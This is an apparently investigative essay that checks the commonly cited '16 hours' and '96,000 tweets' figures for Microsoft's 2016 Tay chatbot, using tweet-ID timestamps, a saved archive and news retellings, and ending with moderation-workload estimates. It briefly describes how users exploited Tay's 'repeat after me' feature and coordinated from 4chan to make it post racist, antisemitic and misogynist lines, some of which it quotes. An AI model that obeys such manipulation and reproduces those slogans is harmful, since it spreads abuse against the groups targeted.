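# The "16 hours and 96,000 tweets" figures for Microsoft's Tay chatbot

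## Tay's day on Twitter and the first reports of the two numbers

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on the morning of Wednesday 23 March 2016. Within hours it was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and abusing women, and Microsoft stopped it shortly after midnight, US Eastern time. People who retell the episode usually say that Tay ran for 16 hours and sent 96,000 tweets. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* gives both numbers in one sentence, but they were first reported separately. Reporters supplied both on 24 March, the day after the launch, and Microsoft gave neither in its public statements.

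Microsoft's Technology and Research group and the team behind its Bing search engine built Tay. They made it talk like a teenage girl and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft called it an experiment in "conversational understanding". The company already had a successful chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had 40 million users by Microsoft's own count, as NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported.

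People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. On Twitter it answered public messages publicly and direct messages privately, and users could also send it photos for comment. According to *Tay AI* on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, Microsoft had also announced Tay on Facebook and Instagram, but Tay never responded to anyone there. The tweets were therefore only part of what Tay wrote that day, and Microsoft did not say how large a part.

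Microsoft also explained little about how Tay composed its replies. It had used public data, stripped of names, and material from an editorial staff that included improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay also kept a record of its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Outsiders had to guess the rest. *Meet Tay, the creepy-realistic robot who talks just like a teen*, a launch-day Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, relied on the example of Xiaoice, which mines Bing's index for human conversations and adds each new chat to its store. Microsoft declined to comment when NPR asked about Tay's algorithm.

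If a user told Tay "repeat after me", it posted whatever words came next, as Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason. Anyone could therefore make an official Microsoft account post a slogan, then take a screenshot and share it. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole...* (2016) traced many of the nastiest posts to this kind of copying.

Copying does not account for all of them. The Verge repeated an example that the Guardian had found, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated that. The writer of MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) got an obscene reply about Taylor Swift after doing little more than doubting that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry.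 (Tay did have some filters for vulgarity, sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News.)

The trouble seems to have increased in the afternoon. Know Your Meme puts the turning point at around 2 pm Eastern, when someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Users there began prompting the bot with the board's favourite themes and comparing results, and the thread drew 315 replies. Just past midnight the account posted its sign-off tweet: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". According to a banner on Tay's website, the bot was "going offline for a while to absorb it all".

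Microsoft was deleting posts by then or soon afterwards. The Verge dates the deletions to the morning of the 24th, while Know Your Meme, relying on a site called SocialHax, says they were under way during the first day. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reports that Microsoft removed every offensive post, but Hernandez (2016), in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* for the trade publication eWeek, found several still up. Both may be right if the reporters checked at different times.

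Microsoft's explanation changed during the 24th. In a short first statement, which The Verge added to its article at 10:52 am Eastern, the company conceded that some of Tay's responses were "inappropriate" and reflected how some people were talking to it. In a fuller version sent to eWeek, AFP and others, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and confirmed that it had taken Tay offline.

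On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in a company blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), that Microsoft was "deeply sorry". He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not say what the oversight was. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing on 30 March, and that the account repeated one line several times a second until it fell silent and went private.

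### The hours

At 10:54 pm on 24 March, Gadget Hacks published *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist*, which said that Microsoft shut Tay off "after just 16 hours". The story had been in the news all day by then, so Gadget Hacks may not have been the first to use the number.

The headline already differs in meaning from the article beneath it. Tay ran for sixteen hours but went wrong much sooner. The Gervais reply, for example, is dated 23 March.

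Every tweet shows when it was posted, so a reporter could calculate the duration from Tay's first and last tweets. Know Your Meme gives the time of the first tweet as 8:14 am. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot...* (2016) gives 1:14 pm, but both link to the same tweet. TechCabal is a Nigerian site, and 8:14 am in New York was 1:14 pm in Lagos. From 8:14 am to just past midnight Eastern is about 16 hours.

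The dates of Tay's run also depend on the time zone. NPR reported that Tay launched on Wednesday and was shut down on Thursday, which is correct on the US east coast. At Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, three hours behind, the sign-off tweet went out a little after nine on Wednesday evening, so the whole run fell within one calendar day.

The Verge wrote that "in the span of 15 hours" Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer and had also declared that it loved feminism. The 15 hours covers only those contradictory posts, so it is consistent with a 16-hour run and is not evidence that Tay was shut down earlier.

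In its fuller statement, Microsoft said that staff "became aware" of the abuse within "the first 24 hours". This figure is even looser, since it gives only the latest point at which staff noticed the abuse and not how long Tay ran. The many reports that Tay turned offensive, or went offline, in "less than 24 hours" or "less than a day" were also accurate but less exact.

### The count

The number of tweets is harder to pin down, because nobody could get it by subtracting one time from another. Three reports of 24 March carry it:

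| Report | Wording |
|---|---|
| The Verge | "more than 96,000 of them!" |
| MIT Technology Review | "over 96,000 tweets so far" |
| Hernandez, for eWeek | "over 96,000 tweets attributed to the account" |

None of the three gives a source for the tweet figure. The most likely source is the tweet counter, the running total of posts that Twitter showed on an account's public profile page. This is an inference, but a fair amount of evidence supports it.

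The tweet count may have come from Tay's Twitter profile. MIT Technology Review gives it in the same sentence as "over 50,000 Twitter followers", and the technology site TechRepublic likewise pairs more than 50,000 followers with "nearly 100,000 tweets". Twitter profiles showed these two totals together near the top of the page. Hernandez's phrase "attributed to the account" also reads like a description of a profile total, and "so far" suggests that the number might still have been going up.

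The Verge also published its article quickly, less than seven hours after the sign-off tweet. It was already online by 6:50 am Eastern on the 24th, when the site first updated it. Its writer describes "searching through Tay's tweets". It seems much more likely that the writer searched for particular phrases and took the total from the top of the page than that the search produced the count.

The tweet count is also missing from places where one would expect it if Microsoft had been giving it out. AFP and NPR both quoted the company's statement, but neither gave a count. There is none in the passages of the statement that the press printed, or in Lee's apology.

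The three reports agree, but they may not be independent confirmations of the figure. They appeared on the same day, and reporters were reading each other's coverage. The Verge took its Gervais example from the Guardian, and Hernandez took a quoted tweet from the Wall Street Journal. All three journalists may have looked at the counter, or one may have looked and the other two copied the number. The wording "more than" or "over" 96,000 fits either case.

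A screenshot of Tay's profile could settle the final number of tweets, but the one Know Your Meme reproduces is from too early in the day. It shows the figures 7,140 and 2,281 by the account's name, apparently the numbers of tweets and followers, in that order. The trending topics beside them include National Puppy Day, which falls on 23 March, so somebody seems to have taken the screenshot in Tay's first hours. It does show that the tweet total was public and that a reporter could simply read it from the profile.

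The same picture from the 24th, with the counter past 96,000, is missing. Two sources may have one. NPR illustrated its story that day with its own screenshot of the profile. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, took several snapshots of the profile's mobile version from 24 March onwards, as Cory Salveson told a mailing list of internet researchers that April.

If the 96,000 figure came from the tweet counter on Tay's profile, it covers public posts, including replies, but not direct messages or anything on Kik and GroupMe. The counter also drops when the owner deletes a post. Since Tay posted nothing more that day after the sign-off tweet, a reading on the morning of the 24th would give the total for the whole run, minus whatever Microsoft had removed by then. Microsoft did not say how many posts it had removed. It may have removed only the offensive ones that people had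 complained about, which would hardly change a figure rounded to the nearest thousand, but this is a guess.

Other reports gave different counts, but none is far enough from 96,000 to suggest a different source. TechRepublic's "nearly 100,000" is probably the same total rounded up. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* gives "less than 24 hours and 90,000 tweets", which could be the total rounded down or an earlier reading of the counter. It wrongly gives 90,000 as the number of tweets Tay needed before it started producing racist replies. Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student at Ohio University who was trying to find a full set of the tweets, also wrote of "more than 90,000" in April.

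Heinz's search did turn up one figure that did not depend on the counter. On the same mailing list, Shulman (2016), the founder of a company that makes tools for collecting tweets, reported an estimate of about 122,000 tweets from other people mentioning Tay's account on 23 and 24 March. Tay mostly tweeted in reply to other users, so the number of tweets it received gives a rough idea of how many it could have sent, and 96,000 replies to about 122,000 messages is believable. The comparison is rough because the 122,000 must include tweets about Tay as well as tweets to it, and an estimate made in mid-April would miss any tweets that users had deleted by then.

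Shulman's search found no tweets from Tay itself over the same two days. He supposed that Microsoft had deleted everything. But the account had been private since 30 March, and his tool could not reach private or deleted tweets, as he told Heinz when she asked.

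## What the saved tweets show about the hours and the count

Shulman's search found none of Tay's own tweets, but news articles from 2016 still contain links to a few of them, and each link includes the tweet's ID. Each ID encodes the time of posting, so the length of Tay's run can be calculated to the second.

### Dating a tweet from its ID

Twitter's engineers introduced this kind of ID in 2010. Twitter's *announcing snowflake* explains that they needed to generate tens of thousands of IDs a second without the machines having to coordinate, and wanted tweets posted at about the same time to have IDs close together. They therefore started each ID with the time. According to the developer documentation of X (formerly Twitter), an ID combines a timestamp, the number of the server that generated it, and a sequence number to separate IDs from the same millisecond.

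The server and sequence numbers take up the last 22 binary digits. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) and ignoring the remainder removes them, leaving the number of milliseconds since Twitter's own starting point in November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts this to milliseconds since the start of 1970, which most computer systems count from.

| Step | First tweet | Sign-off tweet |
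|---|---|---|
| Tweet ID | 712613527782076417 | 712856578567839745 |
| Last 22 binary digits dropped | 169,900,304,742 | 169,958,252,565 |
| 1,288,834,974,657 added | 1,458,735,279,399 | 1,458,793,227,222 |
| Time in UTC | 12:14:39, 23 March | 04:20:27, 24 March |
| US Eastern time | 8:14:39 am, 23 March | 12:20:27 am, 24 March |

The two tweets are 57,947,823 milliseconds apart, or 16 hours, 5 minutes and 48 seconds. Other records match the times of both tweets. TechCabal reported the first tweet at 1:14 pm Lagos time, which is 12:14 UTC, and the saved archive lists the sign-off tweet at 04:20:27 UTC.

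The "16 hours" figure is correct to within six minutes. It is the time from Tay's first public tweet to its last, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) defines it the same way. Microsoft may have switched the software off a little after the last tweet, and the tweet IDs don't show when Tay was available on Kik or GroupMe.

### The saved archive

The tweet count is harder to check, because only a small part of Tay's output seems to survive in a usable form. The saved archive is a single file that a user called Honkware posted as *TayAITweets* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. Each entry has a tweet's ID, text, time and the accounts it was addressed to. The file's description is 28 bytes long, too short to explain who collected the tweets or how. The file was online by August 2023, according to the dataset's change log, but the tweets were probably collected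 much earlier. The newest entry is the sign-off tweet, and there is nothing from Tay's accidental return on 30 March, after which the account was private. This suggests that someone collected the tweets in the six days between the sign-off and the return.

One detail suggests that the archive is genuine. TechCabal's 2016 article links to a tweet with the ID 712832594983780352. The archive has an entry with the same ID, "i love feminism now", posted at 02:45:09 UTC. (That is 14 and a half hours after Tay's first tweet, which fits The Verge's remark that Tay contradicted itself about feminism "in the span of 15 hours".)

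Hugging Face lists the dataset as having between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. The file is 563 kilobytes, and entries like these average a little under 200 bytes, so it probably holds a little over 3,000 tweets, or about 3% of 96,000. The earliest saved tweet is from 01:37:49 UTC, when Tay had already been running for more than 13 hours.

The archive's size may explain why it begins so late. Twitter let outside programs retrieve only about the 3,200 most recent tweets from any account. Someone who asked for everything Tay had posted would have received a file of roughly this length, starting in the middle of the evening. If this guess is right, nobody chose these tweets for their content.

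### How fast Tay tweeted

Sending 96,000 tweets in 16 hours means averaging 6,000 an hour, 100 a minute or 1.67 a second. The extra five minutes and 48 seconds barely change these rates.

Tay did not keep to a steady pace. In the full minute that began at 01:38:00 UTC (9:38 pm Eastern), the archive has 277 tweets, nearly three times the average. Later it thins out dramatically:

| Period, 24 March (UTC) | Tweets in the archive | Rate |
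|---|---|---|
| 01:38:00 to 01:38:59 | 277 | 4.6 a second |
| 01:47:09 to 01:47:28 | 100 | 5.1 a second |
| 01:49:10 to 01:50:50 | 100 | 1 a second |
| 02:15:27 to 02:28:51 | 100 | one every 8 seconds |
| 02:29:01 to 02:45:46 | 99 | one every 10 seconds |

The faster rates are minimums, because Microsoft may have deleted some tweets before anyone saved them. They also come from a few minutes of one evening, and Tay may have tweeted faster at another time of day.

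These rates cannot confirm the total, but they make it more plausible. At 277 tweets a minute, Tay would have needed less than six of its 16 hours to reach 96,000.

The slowdown could mean either that Tay posted less or that most of its later tweets are missing. Pairs of tweets help to decide between these explanations. Tay often sent a user a reply and then, a moment later, a stock invitation to continue in private, such as "I lerve tweeting. But I crush chatting. DM me! <3" (DM is short for direct message). Of the hundred tweets from 01:38:01 to 01:38:22, 14 are such invitations, and each comes within three seconds of another tweet to the same user.

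Between 02:15 and 02:45 the rate is about 97% lower than at 01:38. If tweets had gone missing at random on that scale, very few of these pairs would still be complete. But the archive has eight such invitations from that half hour, and seven still have their partner, which in six cases was posted less than four seconds before the invitation. Tay therefore seems to have slowed down. Microsoft could also have produced this pattern by deleting whole conversations, though it would have had to delete nearly all of them.

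Why Tay slowed down is unclear. It was not yet 10 pm in New York when the rate fell, and users probably didn't all lose interest within a few minutes. Microsoft may have limited the bot while deciding what to do. If so, Tay posted most of its 96,000 tweets in the first thirteen and a half hours, at a rate closer to 7,000 an hour than 6,000.

### The missing 95 minutes

The archive has no tweets between 02:45:46 UTC and the sign-off tweet almost 95 minutes later. From this file alone, a reader might conclude that Tay in effect stopped at 02:45, after 14 and a half hours of activity, especially since the tweets become less frequent just before the gap.

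Four dated tweets suggest otherwise. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) lists them as examples of how Tay changed. It gives a date and time for each, presumably copied from screenshots, but no time zone.

We can work out the time zone of the timestamps because all four tweets must fall between Tay's first tweet and its last. The latest is marked 11:45 am on 24 March, and Tay's run ended at 04:20 UTC that day, so the clock must have been at least 7 hours and 25 minutes ahead of UTC. The earliest is marked 8:32 pm on 23 March, and Tay's run began at 12:14 UTC that day, so the clock was at most about 8 hours and 18 minutes ahead. The only time zone in use in March 2016 that fits those limits is UTC+8, the zone of China, Singapore and Western Australia.

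| Tweet | Time as listed | Time in UTC |
|---|---|---|
| "humans are super cool" | 8:32 pm, 23 March | 12:32, 23 March |
| "i just hate everybody" | 8:59 am, 24 March | 00:59, 24 March |
| A wish that all feminists would die | 11:41 am, 24 March | 03:41, 24 March |
| "Hitler was right" | 11:45 am, 24 March | 03:45, 24 March |

The last two fall well inside the gap in the archive, so by this calculation Tay was still posting, including some of its worst tweets, an hour after the gap began.

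This assumes that the tweets are genuine, that Rivas and colleagues copied the times correctly, and that all four times come from the same time zone. The last assumption matters most. If different people took the screenshots, the 11:45 tweet could have come from a clock in Sydney, 11 hours ahead of UTC, and would then date from 00:45 UTC, before the archive begins. The friendly tweet at 8:32 pm rules Sydney out only if the same clock produced both times. The archive offers a little support for the Hitler tweet being genuine. It has a reply from Tay at 02:17 UTC to the account that later received that tweet, so the user was talking with Tay during the evening.

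If the dating is right, either Microsoft deleted the tweets from the gap or the collector missed them. Deletion seems more likely, since Microsoft was already removing tweets by then. TechCabal links to a tweet complaining that Microsoft should have left the offensive posts up as a warning about AI. Its ID, 712833936364277760, dates it to 02:50 UTC on 24 March (10:50 pm on 23 March in New York), less than five minutes after the gap opens. This supports Know Your Meme's statement that the deletions began during the first day, rather than The Verge's that they began the following morning.

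About 570 tweets are missing from those 95 minutes if Tay kept to its last recorded pace of one every ten seconds, or about 26,000 if it returned to its pace at 01:38.

### What the count includes

If reporters took the 96,000 figure from Tay's tweet counter on the morning of the 24th, Tay probably sent more tweets than that, because Microsoft had already been deleting them for several hours.

The count leaves out Tay's direct messages, as well as its messages on Kik and GroupMe. There may have been many direct messages, since Tay often asked people to switch to them. In one stock line, Tay said this was "so we don't overload every1's feed!"

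The number overstates Tay's activity. Each invitation to chat privately was a separate tweet, so Tay often used two tweets to answer one message. Of the hundred tweets from 01:38:01 to 01:38:22, 26 were prepared lines: 14 invitations, eight stock requests for a picture, and four stock lines built around the day's popular hashtags. A 22-second sample is too small to apply to the whole day, but Microsoft's staff probably wrote the text of a good part of the 96,000 tweets in advance.

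The 96,000 figure covers all of Tay's tweets, not just the offensive ones. The surviving material is a poor basis for measuring the offensive share. Screenshots exaggerate it because people saved the tweets that shocked them. Heinz (2016) made this point in *TayTweets Dataset?* while looking for a complete set, writing that the screenshots would contain the most inflammatory tweets and were only "a fraction of a fraction" of the whole.

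The archive has the opposite fault, because Microsoft had probably removed many of the worst tweets before anyone collected it. In the same sample of a hundred, only one tweet is plainly offensive on its own, a remark about someone being black. Three others are pictures with no text. Most of the rest are phrases like "i got you" and "yes of course".

Even those are hard to judge, because the archive contains only Tay's side of each conversation. "Yes of course" can be harmless or vile depending on the question it answers. Measuring this properly would also require the users' messages, which Heinz did not have either. Shulman had located roughly 122,000 tweets mentioning Tay, which would have cost her about $100. She thought they might be worth the price, but they were less valuable to her without Tay's own tweets.

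## How the numbers changed as the story was retold

Most people who retold the story later seem to have taken the numbers from articles, not from Tay's tweets or profile page. By then the two figures often appeared together. Wikipedia gives both in one sentence, which states that the account was suspended "within 16 hours of its release", after more than 96,000 tweets. The editors cite a Guardian article by Alex Hern for the hours and an article in The Verge for the tweet count, both from 24 March 2016.

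That sentence dates from 2020 at the latest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, the Tay entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a 2020 copy of Wikipedia's article with the same wording. The sentence's footnotes record when Wikipedia's editors consulted each source, which was 25 March 2016 for The Verge and 16 December 2016 for the Guardian. The count may therefore have entered the article the day after Tay's shutdown, but the present pair of footnotes is probably no older than that December. The wording could be older than the footnotes, since editors often add sources to existing sentences.

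Wikipedia may not have been the first to combine the two numbers, since anyone who read two news stories on 24 March could have done it.

The words "so far" in MIT Technology Review's report marked the tweet count as a running total. Wikipedia's version, which joins the count to the 16-hour figure, drops those words. It reads like a final tally, and a reader could easily suppose that Microsoft had released it.

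### Later versions

The first retelling in the table below, Scherer's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), came three days after the shutdown. The essay, written for the Future of Life Institute, mentions the count while discussing who is to blame when a machine learns bad behaviour. *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* (Mind Matters, 2018) mostly quotes other people's coverage. *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, presents Tay as a lesson from history.

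Tay returned to the news in 2025, when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted offensive messages on the same platform. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* compared the two bots, apparently in May. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*, a University of Texas case study, was published in August.

| Retelling | Date | Duration | Count | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | March 2016 | "less than a day" | "nearly 100,000" | None |
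| Mind Matters | 2018 | "Within 16 hours" | "more than 96,000" | The Verge, for the count |
| New America | April 2019 | 16 hours | "over 96,000" | Engadget and The Verge |
| IEEE Spectrum | 2019 | "Within 16 hours" | "more than 95,000" | None |
| Rivas and colleagues, first figure | 2020 | "just one day" | 100,000 | ZDNet |
| Rivas and colleagues, second figure | 2020 | 16 hours | "over 96000" | None |
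| Laptop Mag | About May 2025 | 16 hours | "over 96,000" | None |
| Ethics Unwrapped | August 2025 | "less than 16 hours" | Not given | None at the sentence; Wikipedia is in the bibliography |

In the retellings that give a source for the 96,000 figure, including those in Mind Matters, New America and Wikipedia, the figure goes back to The Verge. The later articles therefore add nothing to the evidence from March 2016, however many of them agree.

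The 16-hour figure in New America's essay is harder to trace. The essay cites two articles about Tay. The one from Engadget is dated 23 March, probably too early to give the length of the run. The one from The Verge says "15 hours", but only about Tay's contradictory posts on feminism. The essay opens by quoting Tay's first and last tweets, so the 16 hours may be its own calculation.

IEEE Spectrum names no source for its version: "Within 16 hours of her release, Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times". Apart from the pronoun and the number, this is almost exactly Wikipedia's sentence. The writer may well have adapted it, or both may have drawn on a third text. It is unclear why 96,000 became 95,000. The change could be a slip, a cautious rounding down, or a separate reading of the tweet counter, which would have dropped as Microsoft deleted tweets. However, nothing in the article suggests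 that the writer had looked at the profile.

Rivas and colleagues give two totals a page apart without commenting on the difference. They credit the larger one to a 2019 ZDNet article by Barbaschow, but TechRepublic had already reported the rounded number, "nearly 100,000 tweets", in 2016. Best Practice AI's *Microsoft's Tay bot project is taken down...* also repeats it, in a quotation that puts followers and tweets together as TechRepublic had done, so the quotation probably came from TechRepublic.

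Their paper carries a 2020 copyright but went onto a preprint server in 2025, where a reader could easily mistake its numbers for new ones.

### Why the figures differ

Most of the variation in the count comes from rounding. "More than 96,000" was reasonably rounded to "nearly 100,000". Rivas and colleagues then dropped the "nearly", which by itself puts the count about 4% above 96,000.

Rounding the tweet count matters more when a writer also rounds the hours. Rivas and colleagues give 100,000 tweets in a day, which is about 4,200 an hour if "a day" means 24 hours. The usual figures, 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, give 6,000 an hour. The rounded figures are a poor guide to how fast Tay tweeted because they lower the rate by 30%, even though both numbers are higher.

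The durations vary partly because some writers gave an upper limit and others turned that limit into a measurement. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) said that Tay "lasted less than a day", and the AI Incident Database says that Microsoft removed it "within 24 hours". Both are correct. But The Independent, in an article about Grok, wrote that Tay "was deleted in just 24 hours". Most readers would take that as the actual length of the run, but it is 50% too long.

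Ethics Unwrapped made a similar change in the other direction, to "less than 16 hours". That is strictly wrong, because the first and last tweets are 16 hours and nearly six minutes apart. "Within 16 hours" is also wrong, taken literally. The six-minute difference hardly matters here, but a rounded figure can turn into an upper limit this way without anyone having measured it.

Other figures count the time since launch instead of the time Tay was running. TechCabal wrote on 24 March that "it's been just over 24 hours", although Tay had by then been silent for hours. Tay had launched at 1:14 pm Lagos time the day before, so the writer was probably working on the article early that afternoon. The screenshots' file names fit this, as they contain times between 10:48 and 11:55 that morning.

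The same explanation might account for the 20-hour figure in *Microsoft's teen AI chatbot is now a really horrible racist* (Sisley, 2016), an article for the magazine Dazed that described "a tense 20 hours for TayTweets". Twenty hours after the launch, it was 8:14 am on the 24th in London, where Dazed has its offices, so a journalist starting work there could have counted back to the launch. However, the article also quotes Microsoft's first statement, which The Verge added to its own story more than 26 hours after the launch. Sisley may have received the statement earlier, or may have written the 20-hour line before it arrived. If she meant that Tay was online for 20 hours, she was wrong by almost four hours.

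A "two days" version seems to come from merging Tay's shutdown with Microsoft's apology. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, says Microsoft apologized and pulled the bot "within two days". Peter Lee's apology did come two days after the launch, but Microsoft had shut Tay down much sooner. The Hustle's *Why, though?* also merges the two events, saying Microsoft took Tay offline and apologized "within 24 hours", which is right for the shutdown but too early for the apology.

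None of these versions gives good reason to doubt the 16 hours calculated from the tweet IDs. Only Sisley's might reflect a real disagreement about how long Tay ran, and she gives no start or end time to support it.

### What the 16 hours measure

A more important change is to what the 16-hour figure measures. Tay was online for 16 hours, but some retellings give this as the time it took to become racist.

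The Gadget Hacks headline made this change on 24 March 2016, and later writers made it too. Rivas and colleagues wrote that "in just 16 hours of interaction, the millennial-minded chatbot became racist". Laptop Mag wrote that "it took only 16 hours" for Tay to reach its level of controversy. All three correctly say elsewhere in the same piece that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours, so they probably didn't have a different timeline in mind. "It took 16 hours" is a snappier way to tell the story, but it merges Tay's corruption with its shutdown.

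Tay became offensive much sooner than that. The Intercept (2025) says the antisemitic posts began "within hours", and IEEE Spectrum says Tay turned offensive "after only a few hours". If Know Your Meme is right that the turning point was the 4chan thread at around 2 pm Eastern, it came less than six hours after launch.

The mistake makes Microsoft look better, because a reader who thinks Tay took 16 hours to turn racist will also think the company shut it down almost immediately. According to Know Your Meme's timeline, Tay kept tweeting for ten more hours after turning racist.

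Rivas and colleagues also make the opposite mistake when they write that Tay went from "humans are super cool" to "i just hate everybody" in "minutes". The times in their table put the two tweets nearly twelve and a half hours apart, if both come from the same clock. The tweets were to different people, and the gap between them doesn't show when Tay's behaviour changed.

### What the 96,000 tweets measure

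The tweet count has changed meaning in more ways than the 16-hour figure has. The Verge's article gave it in an aside, "(more than 96,000 of them!)", about the tweets the writer was searching through.

Mind Matters quotes that passage in full but introduces it with its own claim that Tay's "ability to be nasty exceeded that of any individual human", which makes 96,000 look like a measure of nastiness. The Verge had mentioned the number while making a different point, that many of the worst tweets were copies.

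Other writers get a similar effect by putting the count next to the abuse. The Hustle says that Tay "tweeted 96k+ times, rapidly deteriorating" into praise for Hitler. The Next Web gives no count, but its phrase "16 hours and a tirade of Tweets" makes the whole output sound like abuse. None of this is quite false, but a hurried reader could conclude that Tay posted 96,000 racist tweets.

IEEE Spectrum is more careful because it separates the total number of tweets from the abusive share, which it calls "a troubling percentage" without giving a figure.

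Other retellings treat the count as the point at which Tay turned offensive, which puts the change at the end of its run. Popular Science did this with its figure of 90,000, and Laptop Mag says that Tay had "devolved" after "sending and replying to over 96,000 tweets". Tay would have sent about 35,000 tweets by 2 pm at an even pace. Its pace was far from even, but the offensive posts clearly started long before the total reached 90,000. Laptop Mag's wording also mixes Tay's own tweets with the ones that people sent to it.

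Rivas and colleagues use the tweet count for two opposite purposes. Early in the paper, they present it as a sign of success, writing that Tay was "so engaging that it produced 100,000 tweets in just one day". A page later, they mention the 96,000 tweets in the same sentence as the research team losing control of the situation.

New America's essay joins the two numbers without any of these problems. It counts the hours from first message to last and says that the content of the 96,000 tweets "ranged from fun novelty to full Nazi".

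## Does the volume show that moderation was impossible?

Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, more than people can check. Anyone who defends Microsoft by concluding that nobody could have prevented the abuse is assuming that Tay had to tweet that much, and that moderation means a person reading every tweet.

Nobody writing about Tay seems to have argued in full that the volume of tweets made moderation impossible. The nearest thing is a sentence by the journalist Sarah Jeong, from a Motherboard article that Boing Boing (2016) excerpted. Jeong had interviewed Twitter bot makers, including Rob Dubbin, who polices a bot called Olivia Taters by hand. Jeong wrote that policing by hand "would be impossible at the rate that @TayandYou tweeted at people". But Dubbin was criticising the rate itself. He was amazed that anyone would decide "This thing is going to tweet ten thousand times an hour" and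 expect not to regret it.

Scherer also comes close, in a passage about blame. He writes that an AI system might take in "more data than any human could ever hope to sift through", and then gives Tay's nearly 100,000 tweets as an illustration. His point is that it may be hard to find out afterwards where a system learned something. He does not say that Microsoft was unable to check what Tay posted, and he expects the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from this kind of corruption. (The illustration is also slightly off, since the 96,000 tweets are what Tay sent and not what it learned from.)

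Rivas and colleagues mention the 96,000 tweets and the team's loss of control together, but they later say that better design and moderation of the inputs would have prevented Tay's failure.

### How many moderators Tay needed

If Microsoft had required a person to approve every tweet before it appeared, and each check took ten seconds, 96,000 tweets would have taken about 267 hours of work, or 17 people reading throughout the 16 hours. The busiest full minute in the saved archive had 277 tweets, which would have required 47 people.

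Ten seconds per tweet is an assumption. A moderator could approve "i got you" at a glance, but would have to read the user's message before approving "yes of course", and might need to look up a name or a slogan. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the review time.

| Time per tweet | Total work | People needed at the average rate | People needed at 277 tweets a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
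| 5 seconds | 133 hours | 9 | 24 |
| 10 seconds | 267 hours | 17 | 47 |
| 30 seconds | 800 hours | 50 | 139 |
| 60 seconds | 1,600 hours | 100 | 277 |

Nobody can do this work for 16 hours without stopping. If moderators worked 45 minutes of every hour, in two eight-hour shifts, spending ten seconds on each tweet would take 46 people at the average rate. Keeping enough moderators on all day to handle the busiest minute would take 124. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that larger team would have cost about $20,000. Microsoft had more than 100,000 employees, so it could have afforded this for a day.

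Reviewing every tweet indefinitely would have cost much more. Microsoft did not plan to switch Tay off after 16 hours, and at the same average rate, a bot running around the clock would post 144,000 tweets a day. Checking them would take 400 hours of reading a day and cost about $2.9 million a year at the same wage, not counting breaks. That cost is a fair reason not to make human review permanent, but a weak reason to skip it at launch.

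A smaller team would have fallen behind when Tay was busy. Seventeen people checking a tweet every ten seconds can approve 102 a minute. If Tay wrote 277 a minute for ten minutes, 1,750 tweets would be waiting at the end, and the last would appear about 17 minutes late. After an hour at that pace, the delay would be an hour and 43 minutes, and most users would have given up on the conversation.

The volume does matter when moderators make mistakes. Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that painted pictures, told Popular Science that most reply bots are open to political attacks, even if the attacks work "only 0.05% of the time". That figure was probably not a measurement, but 0.05% of 96,000 is 48 tweets, and a few dozen screenshots would have been enough for a bad news story. The volume therefore makes it very hard to promise that nothing offensive will get through, though it would be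 much easier to keep the number down to a few dozen.

The table probably overstates the work, though. Moderators didn't need to recheck Tay's stock lines each time it used one. If those lines made up 26% of its tweets all day, as they did in the small sample from the archive, the estimate at ten seconds per tweet would fall from 267 hours to 197. Moderators could also have approved a common phrase once for harmless contexts.

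Using software to choose which tweets people checked would have reduced the work most. If a filter had held back 5% of the tweets, people would have had 4,800 to check, which is 40 hours of work at a generous 30 seconds each. Three people could have kept up with the average rate of tweets over the 16 hours.

Noticing the problem would have taken even less work. One person reading random tweets at ten seconds each can read 360 an hour. If only 1% of Tay's tweets had been offensive, that person would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one within the hour. According to Know Your Meme's timeline, Tay kept running for about ten hours after 4chan found it. Microsoft could have stopped the bot much sooner by checking only a small fraction of its tweets.

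Built In's *How To Filter Microsoft's Hitler-Loving AI* (2016) similarly says that a team of moderators could have shut Tay down immediately. The article is partly an advertisement for moderation tools, and making the job sound easy helps sell them, but the arithmetic supports this claim.

### Whether Tay had to tweet so much

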